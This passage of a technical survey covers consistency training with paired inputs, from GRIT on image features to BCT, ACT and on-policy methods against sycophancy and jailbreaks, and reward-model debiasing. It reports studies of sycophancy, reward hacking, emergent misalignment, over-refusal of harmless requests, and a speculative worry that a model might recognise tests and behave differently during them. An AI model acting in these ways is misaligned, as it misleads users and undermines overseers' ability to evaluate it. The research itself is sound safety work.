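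Word embeddings provide an early example of poor coverage. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, removing the directions spanned by a set of word pairs has the same effect as training on perfectly unbiased text. But if the set of pairs is incomplete, traces of gender remain. The paper suggests this is why Gonen and Goldberg could still group words by gender after other researchers had removed the gender direction using a handful of pairs.

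To measure the effects of coverage and noise separately, Bai and colleagues built CueMNIST, a version of MNIST with two coloured areas beside each digit that serve as cues. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Each cue independently matches the label 95% of the time in training, but both indicate the wrong label at test. Of the 96 features, 64 represent the digit, two represent the cues and 30 represent irrelevant colour patches. The correct choice is therefore to remove two known directions, and the researchers set GRIT to remove two. They add noise directly to the feature differences.

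They first weakened the signal for one cue. With 256 pairs and equal signals, GRIT's test accuracy was 75.9%. When the average squared difference for one cue was 1/64 of that for the other, accuracy fell to 3.4%. With no variation in that cue, it was 0.02%. The number of pairs and the noise were the same in all three cases, so the drop came entirely from poor coverage of that cue.

The second comparison varied the number of pairs, with equal signals and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The table's subspace error is the largest part of any unstable direction that GRIT failed to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

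| Pairs | Subspace error | Test accuracy, GRIT | Test accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.129 | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 0.064 | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 80.0% | 71.4% |

Removing the two true directions gave 80.3%, so GRIT with 4,096 pairs was almost as good as possible. Its subspace error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ at the larger pair counts, as the theorem predicts. The penalty stopped improving after 256 pairs, which fits the toy model, where the penalty shrinks useful weights even with more pairs.

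With only 64 pairs, the penalty did better, because deleting a badly estimated direction can be worse than discouraging its use. It also did better with 256 pairs when the noise standard deviation was 0.3 (39.1% against 35.9%). At 4,096 pairs, the comparison may favour GRIT somewhat. In nine of ten repetitions, the strongest penalty that Bai and colleagues tried did best in validation, so an even stronger one might have scored higher. GRIT also had an advantage because it was given the correct number of directions to remove.

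### Results on pretrained image features

Bai and colleagues then compared the two methods on CLIP features of real datasets, where the unstable directions are unknown. They used 256 pairs of recoloured digits for ColoredMNIST and 240 pairs of birds on opposite backgrounds for Waterbirds. They averaged each result over ten training runs.

| Training | ColoredMNIST, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
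|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary with a penalty | 57.2% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary with GRIT | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 30.9% | 79.8% |
| Group DRO with a penalty | 61.5% | 81.7% |
| Group DRO with GRIT | 68.0% | 81.9% |

On Waterbirds, the classifiers trained without a pair method also had both images of every pair as labelled examples. On ColoredMNIST, no method used the paired copies as labelled examples. The gains therefore come from knowing which images are paired, not from extra labelled images.

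If GRIT's classifier no longer uses colour, its 67.9% accuracy on ColoredMNIST means that it correctly tells digits 0–4 from 5–9 by shape about 86% of the time. Some of its errors may occur because a linear classifier on CLIP features cannot separate the two groups perfectly.

GRIT improved all eight training objectives on both datasets. The penalty did better than GRIT in only one of the 16 comparisons, on Waterbirds, where a method that makes the distribution of losses similar across environments scored 78.6% with the penalty and 76.3% with GRIT. Some of GRIT's leads over the penalty are too small to be strong evidence that it is better. For group DRO on Waterbirds, for example, the 95% confidence interval for GRIT's advantage runs from −0.4 to 1.0 points.

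Pairs also help less when the developer already has good annotations. On Waterbirds, GRIT added 17.4 points to ordinary training but only 2.1 to group DRO. On ColoredMNIST, it added 37.1 points to group DRO, but there the groups were based on the label and the training source, and group DRO had no annotations of each digit's colour.

### Two attributes at once

UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes, illustrates coverage with real features. Bai and colleagues kept the total at 256 pairs and changed only the mixture. The first two accuracy columns give results when one attribute contradicts the car type and the other matches it.

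| Pairs for GRIT | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 background, 128 object | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Pairs of one kind worked very well against the attribute in which they differed but left the classifier vulnerable to the other. Combining half as many pairs of each kind gave much better worst-group accuracy than using either kind alone. The penalty followed the same pattern, and its worst-group accuracy was within four points of GRIT's for all three collections. The mixture of pairs therefore mattered far more here than the training method.

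The best way to balance a mixture of background and object pairs is unclear. Changing the background moves CLIP's features much further than changing the object, with an average squared difference of 61.0 compared with 16.2. In the equal mixture, the object pairs therefore supplied only about 21% of the total variation. Bai and colleagues also tried 54 background pairs and 202 object pairs, which made the total variation from each type about equal, but worst-group accuracy fell to 67.9%. In theory, equal variation maximises the weakest signal only when each attribute corresponds to its own clean direction, and CLIP's features don't fully meet that condition.

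Using sixteen times as many pairs, 2,048 of each kind, still raised worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points, to 77.4%. A developer with a fixed budget who suspects a second nuisance attribute would probably do better to make some pairs for it than to make more of the first kind.

### Dependence on validation data

The figures above depend on choosing a good value of $r$ for GRIT. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Bai and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation images. When they weighted the same UrbanCars validation images to resemble the training distribution, GRIT's worst-group accuracy with the equal mixture fell from 71.9% to 51.7%, and the mixture's advantage over background pairs alone shrank from 15 points to about 2. The penalty's accuracy fell further, from 68.3% to 29.9%, because this validation usually led them to choose the weakest strength available.

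On ColoredMNIST, they chose the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across three validation sets, in which colour contradicted the label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. A rule that follows colour scores 90%, 80% and 70% on these sets, while a perfect shape rule scores 75% on each, so shape has the higher minimum. Without the third set, the minimum would be 80% for colour and 75% for shape, and the procedure would favour colour. The first two sets match the training data, so the developer still needs some evidence that the correlation can weaken, though not a sample of the full reversal at test.

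### Frozen features and a linear subspace

GRIT takes little computation because it keeps the network fixed, so it only has to process each image once and compute one set of directions. But the classifier can use only the information already in the pretrained features. If the network barely encodes the difference between two similar birds, removing background information from the features won't add it. Training the whole network could teach it new features, but would take more computation and increase the risk of memorising the pairs.

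For the same reason, these scores can't be ranked against those of methods that train the whole network. Surner and colleagues' scores for corrective updates are higher than GRIT's, but they used different networks, pairs and validation procedures, and their Waterbirds-100 is a different training set from the one used here. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their absolute accuracies with the original benchmarks. Their experiments do support comparing GRIT with a penalty given the same features and pairs.

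The assumption that one linear subspace holds all the unstable variation is the hardest to check. Research on word embeddings has the same problem. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) sets out to test the assumption, and *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) examines the further expectation that a few leading directions capture most of the bias. This expectation fails for image features on UrbanCars, where it took 151 directions to account for 90% of the variation in background pairs and 166 for object pairs. The leading directions of the two overlapped strongly. Bai and colleagues let GRIT remove at most 128 of the 512 directions, so it could not have removed all the variation, and its success on UrbanCars must come from removing the most harmful part.

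The assumption can fail completely. Suppose a network stores a digit's shape in one feature, which takes the values $+2$ and $-2$ for two shapes in red and $+1$ and $-1$ for the same shapes in green. Recolouring a digit changes this feature, so GRIT could delete it and lose the shape, even though the feature's sign reveals the shape in either colour. A more flexible classifier could not recover the shape after the deletion. Bai and colleagues suggest learning a nonlinear description of the unstable variation instead. In this example, that would require some way to tell from the pairs that the feature's size is irrelevant but its sign is not.

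## Pairs of prompts in language-model training

The methods described so far correct classifiers, whose outputs are easy to compare because they come from a short list of classes. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and two good replies to the same question may share few words. Researchers therefore usually record the model's reply to one prompt in a pair and train the model to behave the same way on the other.

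### A question with and without an opinion

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) calls the two members of such a pair the clean prompt and the wrapped prompt. The clean prompt is a request on its own, and the wrapped prompt is the same request with an irrelevant cue added. In one example, the clean prompt is the question of what 2 + 2 is, with 5 as answer A and 4 as answer B. The wrapped prompt adds the user's remark that they like answer A before the same question. The question and its options are the content, and the user's preference is the nuisance attribute. A model that answers B to the clean prompt but A to the wrapped one is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong.

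Most of the consistency penalties in earlier sections treat the two members of a pair alike. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time on clean prompts and 60% on wrapped ones. A penalty on the difference falls whether the 60% rises or the 95% drops, so training could settle at 80% for both. Irpan and colleagues avoid this by recording the model's behaviour on the clean prompt before training starts and using it as a fixed target for the wrapped prompt. This also rules out the constant predictor as an easy solution, because one reply to every prompt would not match the recorded replies.

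### Matching the reply

Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced the simplest version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. Write a wrapped version of each clean prompt.
2. Generate a reply $y$ to the clean prompt, using the model's weights $\theta_0$ from before training.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce $y$ in response to the wrapped prompt.

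The loss is the ordinary one for fine-tuning a language model on example replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the recorded reply a high probability despite the cue. Irpan and colleagues train on the data once. They need no correct answers, because the model supplies the targets.

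### Matching the activations

A developer can also match the values the network computes before it starts to reply. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. These lists make up the residual stream, and the values after each layer are called activations.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations would help, using a procedure called activation patching. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean prompt and recorded its activations at every layer and token. They then ran it on the wrapped prompt, after padding the prompts to the same length, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones. They patched only the prompt, not the model's reply. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time with patching, compared with 49% without it. Patching a single layer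 gave 65%.

The 86% is probably close to the maximum. Without a suggested answer, the model answers 61% of the same kind of question correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it picks each one 13% of the time, so it would avoid the user's choice about 87% of the time if the suggestion had no influence.

Patching isn't practical in use, because someone would have to supply the clean version of every prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the network to produce the clean activations itself. If $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, the loss is

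$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the clean activations as constants, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the network processes the wrapped prompt.

The average covers all layers, but only the tokens in the longest suffix the two prompts share. In the arithmetic example, the user's remark comes first, so the shared suffix is the whole question. The remark can still affect the activations there, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. In early trials, matching at every position made the model's behaviour diverge, and restricting the loss to the suffix made training more stable. If the user adds their opinion after the question, however, the shared suffix may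 be only the marker that ends the prompt.

### Why the model writes its own targets

A developer could instead fine-tune on a stored collection of good replies. Irpan and colleagues give two reasons why such a collection goes out of date.

**Stale specifications.** Stored replies become outdated when developers change their guidelines on how a model should respond. Suppose a company's chatbot used to refer users to a doctor for every question about medication, and the company now wants it to state the standard dose. Training on the old chatbot's replies would teach the new model the old policy. With BCT, the developer only has to get the model to follow the new policy on clean prompts and then generate new targets.

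**Stale capabilities.** Stored replies often come from an older, weaker model, and training a stronger model to imitate them can make it worse at unrelated tasks.

Even when a model generates its own training targets, people still have to choose the clean prompts, decide which cues are irrelevant, and filter out prompts on which the model already behaves badly.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested these ideas on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They built training pairs from three sets of questions, always making the user prefer a wrong answer. They then used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to measure how often the models avoided a wrong answer suggested in the prompt and how accurate they were without any suggestion.

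They compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. One was fine-tuning on replies that Chua and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs in which the model's reply to the clean prompt was preferred to its reply to the wrapped prompt. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of wrong suggestions avoided and the second is accuracy on the unmodified MMLU questions.

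| Model | Before training | GPT-3.5 Turbo replies | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
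| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT reduced sycophancy in all five models, by 10 to 13 points on the Gemma models and 3 on Gemini. It changed MMLU accuracy by less than two points. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models, but on Gemini its improvement of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

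Much of the sycophancy remained after BCT. Using the same estimate of ordinary errors as for the patching test, we calculate that BCT closed between 30% and 45% of the gap between each model's original score and the score we'd expect if suggestions had no influence.

The clearest evidence for stale capabilities is that Gemini lost 24 points of MMLU accuracy after training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies. In separate experiments where the old replies came from a model one generation behind, accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh replies. It's unclear how much of the loss comes from the older model's weaker abilities and how much from its different style. Irpan and colleagues suggest testing this by exchanging replies between two equally capable models.

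Training on pairs also made the models refuse harmful requests more reliably. BCT had the larger effect, but it also made some models refuse more harmless requests.

BCT and ACT affect the network's activations differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even as its replies became more alike. ACT kept the activations close but barely reduced the BCT loss. Replies can therefore match even when activations don't, just as an image classifier can predict the same class from different features.

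### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT records its target replies once and then trains on that fixed set. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches a model to memorise surface features of the training replies. Their alternative uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives the clean prompt. The student receives the wrapped prompt, writes a reply, and is trained using the probability the teacher assigns to each token of that reply.

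For each token $y_t$ of the student's reply, they compute

$$\delta_t = \log p_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}},\, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the user suggests C, a wrong answer. If the student writes C with probability 0.4 and the teacher gives it probability 0.05, then $\delta = \log 8 \approx 2.1$, and training makes C less likely. If the student writes the correct answer D with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, then $\delta \approx -0.6$, and training makes D more likely. Averaged over the student's choices, $\delta$ is the KL divergence from the student's probabilities to the teacher's.

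This matters most for long replies. BCT trains the model only on replies written without the suggestion, so if the trained model still starts to argue for the user's answer, it is continuing a kind of text that BCT did not train it on. On-policy training includes such openings because the student generates them, and the teacher's probabilities push the student back towards what it would have written without the suggestion.

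Han and colleagues trained three open models on 14,222 pairs of MMLU questions and tested them on 6,000 pairs made from other MMLU questions. Before training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. This rate fell to 11.2% with BCT and 8.1% with on-policy training.

Some of those choices are ordinary mistakes, so they also report the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model picks the suggested answer when the user suggests it than when nobody does. BCT lowered this rate by 36–72%, depending on the model, and on-policy training lowered it by 76–85%. The training and test questions come from the same collection and have the same format, so these results don't establish how well the gains carry over to ordinary conversation.

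The methods also differed in their side effects. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, BCT lowered scores on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training stayed within about 7 points of the original. BCT's drops were much worse than any effect it had on MMLU accuracy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. The models, training settings and tests all differ, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but a developer shouldn't assume that self-generated replies are harmless.

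On-policy training takes more computation, because the student must write new replies at every step and the teacher must score them. Han and colleagues compared it only with fine-tuning on recorded replies, so it isn't known how it compares with DPO.

They also reversed the usual arrangement and gave the extra text to the teacher. In one example, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt adds a reminder that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the student's prompt contains only the question. The reminder is a nuisance attribute because a good reply mentions the danger with or without it. On questions from areas of safety not covered in training, on-policy training beat fine-tuning on the teacher's replies for two of three models and matched it for the third.

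### Matching other parts of the network

Each transformer layer has two main parts. The attention part determines how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) match these parts instead of the residual stream.

**MLP states.** For a shared token whose internal MLP values are $h$ on the clean prompt and $\tilde h$ on the wrapped one, the loss is the cosine distance

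$$1 - \frac{\tilde h \cdot h}{\lVert \tilde h\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

It depends only on the direction of the two lists of numbers, so the network can't reduce it by shrinking the values. Gautam and colleagues keep the MLP's weights fixed and train only the attention part, so attention has to pass on information that leads to the same MLP values with or without the cue.

**Attention weights.** The attention weights for a token add up to one, like probabilities, so the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weights on the two prompts. This loss discourages the model from attending to the user's opinion when it processes the question.

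On average over five models, matching attention weights reduced the biased reasoning rate on held-out prompts to 0.019 of its original value, and matching MLP states reduced it to 0.19. Both did substantially better than BCT. On a second test with MMLU questions, ACT did best, at 0.03.

Matching internal states did not work for every fault. Some Gemma models write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. BCT with calm replies as targets nearly eliminated this, but ACT and both new methods made it worse. Gautam and colleagues explain that the distress develops across the replies, whereas ACT and the new methods compare activations only on text that the two prompts share.

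They also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one fault affects others. Matching MLP states on sycophancy pairs raised the model's average frustration score from 4.5 to 5.9 out of 10. BCT against frustration lowered that score to 0.5, but raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 49% to 87%. They think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. A model with a low disagreement rate on one kind of pair therefore still needs to be tested for other behaviour.

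The analysis of Gemma 3 4B supports the earlier finding that BCT works differently. The three methods that match internal states shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different one. A further test used questions where a model trained to match internal states had resisted the user's suggestion and the original model had not. Copying the trained model's activations at one middle layer into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on these questions.

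### Agreement preserves the clean behaviour

The main objection to all these methods is that the clean reply may itself be bad. The BCT loss makes the problem precise. Let $p_{\mathrm{clean}}$ be the original model's distribution over replies to the clean prompt and $p_\theta$ the trained model's distribution over replies to the wrapped one. Averaged over the recorded replies, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}\big] = H(p_{\mathrm{clean}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{clean}},\, p_\theta).$$

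The first term, the entropy of the clean replies, doesn't depend on $\theta$. The second is lowest, at zero, when the trained model replies to the wrapped prompt exactly as the original model replied to the clean one. Perfect training therefore gives wrapped prompts the same rate of every fault that clean prompts had:

| Fault | Rate on clean prompts | Rate on wrapped prompts | Wrapped rate after perfect training |
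|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggests | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Inventing a reference | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Arithmetic errors, where the cue is "check your work" | 20% | 10% | 20% |

These illustrative figures show an improvement, no change and a deterioration. In the last row, the developer chose the wrong prompt as the target, because the cue makes the model more accurate.

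Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to avoid this. But their method also teaches a model to repeat its factual mistakes on wrapped prompts, because the targets include wrong answers it gives without any suggestion.

### When consistency training entrenched a fault

Africa and Mani (2026) tested the objection in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults, then measured how often the fault occurred before and after consistency training.

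The title covers a wider range of methods than clean-to-wrapped training. Five of the seven methods they tested produce new training replies in other ways:

- choosing the reply the model is most confident in
- using a separate model to choose between replies generated in different ways
- keeping only replies that agree across answer formats
- having the model revise its own draft
- having the model score its own reply

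The third method is related to invariance pairs, since the answer format shouldn't affect the content, but it only filters replies to the original prompt. The other two methods are BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani describe their BCT both as fine-tuning on a sampled reply and as matching token probabilities over the suffix of the two prompts, so it may not be identical to the original BCT.

The table gives the average change in how often each fault occurred, in percentage points, and the number of runs out of 20 in which the fault became rarer.

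| Deliberately trained fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 (20 runs) | −48.5 (19 runs) |
| Emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training) | −17.2 (19 runs) | −17.5 (19 runs) |
| Judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambience | +9.5 (6 runs) | −13.2 (14 runs) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2 runs) | +10.0 (7 runs) |

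Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking. ACT clearly increased sycophancy. BCT increased it on average, but a split of 7 runs to 13 could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.26$). Neither method had a consistent effect on the restaurant task, which is the closest to the spurious correlations in image datasets.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement between paired prompts suppresses unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. In their models, reward hacking took many forms, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result on sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain the difference by noting that the models in that study mostly gave good replies to clean prompts, while their own were already sycophantic, often even in reply to clean prompts.

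This fits the objection, but the increase in sycophancy may come partly from how they built the pairs. In their example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the wrapped prompt, the user says they think it is 14 and asks whether that's right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so a correct reply to it would be a good target, but the model may have learned to add approval even when nobody had given an answer. The two prompts also end in different words, which leaves ACT with almost no shared suffix to match.

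Two further experiments limit how far the result applies. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base version of Llama 3.1, which hasn't had the usual training to act as an assistant, but changed it by −0.2 points in the version that has. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their own most likely replies, without selecting or revising them, sycophancy changed by only −0.7 points. This suggests that selecting or revising replies caused the increase in the methods that do so. BCT and ACT do neither, so this finding doesn't explain their results.

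Developers should reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and test for harmful behaviour again afterwards. They can also measure these faults on the clean prompts first, which takes little effort and shows whether the targets are worth copying.

### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the increase in sycophancy but still argue that developers should make self-consistency an explicit training objective. They argue mainly that some faults are invisible in a single reply. A reply that agrees with the user can look reasonable until we compare it with the reply to a user who held the opposite view. Standard training scores each reply separately, without that comparison.

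They define a function $\phi$ that takes two prompts and their replies. For sycophancy, it equals $-1$ if the prompts ask the same thing, the users reveal different preferences and the replies differ in meaning. Otherwise it is 0. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective, such as the probability of correct replies. This is the weighted sum from the section on penalties, with a judgement about meaning in place of a numerical distance. The required relation need not be equality. For example, a model that accepts a statement should reject any statement that contradicts it, so $\phi$ can also cover edits that should change the answer.

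Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two replies are consistent is easier than writing a correct reply, and that language models can do much of the checking. They also hope that training on many kinds of consistency will teach models a general habit of consistency, as training on varied instructions taught them to follow new ones. They support these claims with argument and earlier experiments, but the general habit is still a prediction.

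They note that a model could satisfy $\phi$ with vague, overcautious replies that never contradict each other, so they recommend training for helpfulness at the same time or limiting how far the model may move from its original behaviour. They also note that strict consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context. A more speculative worry is that a model trained to be consistent everywhere might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise tests and behave differently during them. They reply that a model that describes its own behaviour accurately would also be easier to oversee.

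The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A model that accepts the user's wrong answer and also gives that answer when nobody suggests it gets the best possible value of $\phi$. Only the ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the error, and Pres and colleagues include it to prevent trivial solutions. Africa and Mani's experiments include no such objective with correct answers during consistency training, so they show the danger of training for agreement alone. Neither paper shows whether adding one would have prevented the increase in sycophancy.

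### Cues that sometimes matter

All these methods assume that the cue is irrelevant, but the same cue can matter in one conversation and not in another. One of Irpan and colleagues' wrapped prompts includes the claim that a maths expert usually gives a certain wrong answer to 2 + 2. The model should ignore this claim because it can answer correctly without help, but on a hard question an expert's opinion is evidence about the right answer.

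Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on questions with four options and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. If the model gives option B a 30% chance and the expert chooses B, Bayes' rule raises it to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2/3} \approx 84\%.$$

If the model had given B only a 1% chance, the expert's choice would raise that to about 11%, and the model should keep its own answer. Training it to ignore expert opinions gives the right result here but the wrong one in the first case.

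The choice of suggestions can also create a new spurious correlation. In the sycophancy pairs used by Irpan and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, the user always suggests a wrong answer. A model could learn from this that the suggested option is usually wrong, and then avoid it even when the user is right. Such a model would still score well on tests that use only wrong suggestions. Including correct suggestions in training would remove the correlation, and including them in testing would show whether the model ignores the user's opinion or has learned to oppose it.

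A user's circumstances can also change what counts as a good reply. In one of Africa and Mani's pairs, the user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that they are willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The warning against gambling with emergency savings should stay, but a financial adviser would want to know the client's attitude to risk. Irpan and colleagues likewise warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may start to ignore too much.

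Expertise is especially difficult for BCT because the target is a complete reply. The earlier example of the nurse requires holding only the dose fixed, which BCT can't do. Pres and colleagues allow for such differences in principle, since they want replies to be independent of a user's background only where that background isn't relevant to the task. Where two groups of users have different values, each reply should follow the principles of the user's own group and not impose the other group's.

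A developer can preserve useful differences by removing only the irrelevant detail when writing the clean prompt. Suppose a pharmacist states a wrong maximum dose and asks whether it's correct. The clean prompt should keep the profession and remove only the stated dose. The target reply can then be as technical as a pharmacist would want, and the model learns to disregard the wrong figure while still taking into account who is asking.

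## Pairs of answers in reward-model training

Many language models learn from the scores of a reward model, a network that takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. The reward model itself learns from people's choices in preference pairs. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

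Training raises this probability for the answers people picked. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

People often pick longer answers, or answers with headings and lists, so the reward model may learn to reward length and formatting for their own sake. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among such features. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data of the same kind doesn't help.

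### How a small bias grows

A bird classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes only on the photographs it happens to receive. A language model writes the reward model's inputs itself, and training pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates. Developers usually add a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best language model under this objective is

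$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that bulleted and plain answers are equally good, but the reward model scores bulleted ones 0.5 higher. This is a mild bias, equivalent to preferring the bulleted answer 62% of the time. If the reference model uses bullets in 20% of its answers and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of bullets by $e^5 \approx 148$, and the trained model uses them 97% of the time.

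### How Crome builds its pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to remove such biases without naming them. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 human-style preference pairs in a dataset called UltraFeedback and adds generated ones:

1. For each question, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer.
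2. The same model rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. It improves rejected answers and damages preferred ones, and the better version in each new pair gets the preference label.
3. Two answers to one question are paired with an unrelated question and labelled a tie.

In a worked example from the preprint that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The listed attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The version with damaged accuracy includes the false claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. The version with damaged format keeps the explanations but drops the table. These edits change the correct judgement, whereas the ties serve as invariance pairs.

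A filter then keeps only the generated pairs for which an ordinary reward model's preference probability differs from the label by more than 0.2, where a tie label counts as 0.5. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

For a tie, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores. The loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big] = \log\big(2\cosh(\Delta/2)\big) \approx \log 2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{8},$$

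where the approximation holds for small $\Delta$. The loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so a tie label is a consistency penalty in another form. Srivastava and colleagues add it to the preference loss with a weight of 1. Their printed formula has one minus sign too many, which would push the scores apart, but their text makes the intention clear.

### Two answers to an unrelated question

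One of their neutral pairs has two summaries of the themes in *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher. The replacement question asks a programmer how two standards for connecting devices, RS232 and RS485, differ. Neither summary answers it, so it no longer matters which one describes the play better. The summaries still differ in length and wording, and the tie label trains the reward model to ignore these differences when scoring.

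Changing the question changes which differences between two answers count as content, as changing the task does in the two versions of Waterbirds-100. Presenting the same two answers under an unrelated question requires no rewriting and no list of spurious attributes. It also counters a side effect of the edits. Making an answer clearer often makes it longer, so a reward model could learn from the edited pairs to reward length. The unrelated question teaches the model that the extra length has no value there.

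However, a reward model can satisfy every one of these ties and still be biased on relevant answers. Suppose its score is

$$r = \text{relevance} \times (\text{quality} + \text{length}).$$

Relevance is zero under an unrelated question, so both answers score zero whatever their length. Under the original question, the longer answer still gets a bonus. This formula fits the 2025 preprint's own description of what the ties teach, which is to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A network may well learn to ignore length in relevant answers too, but only experiments can show whether it does.

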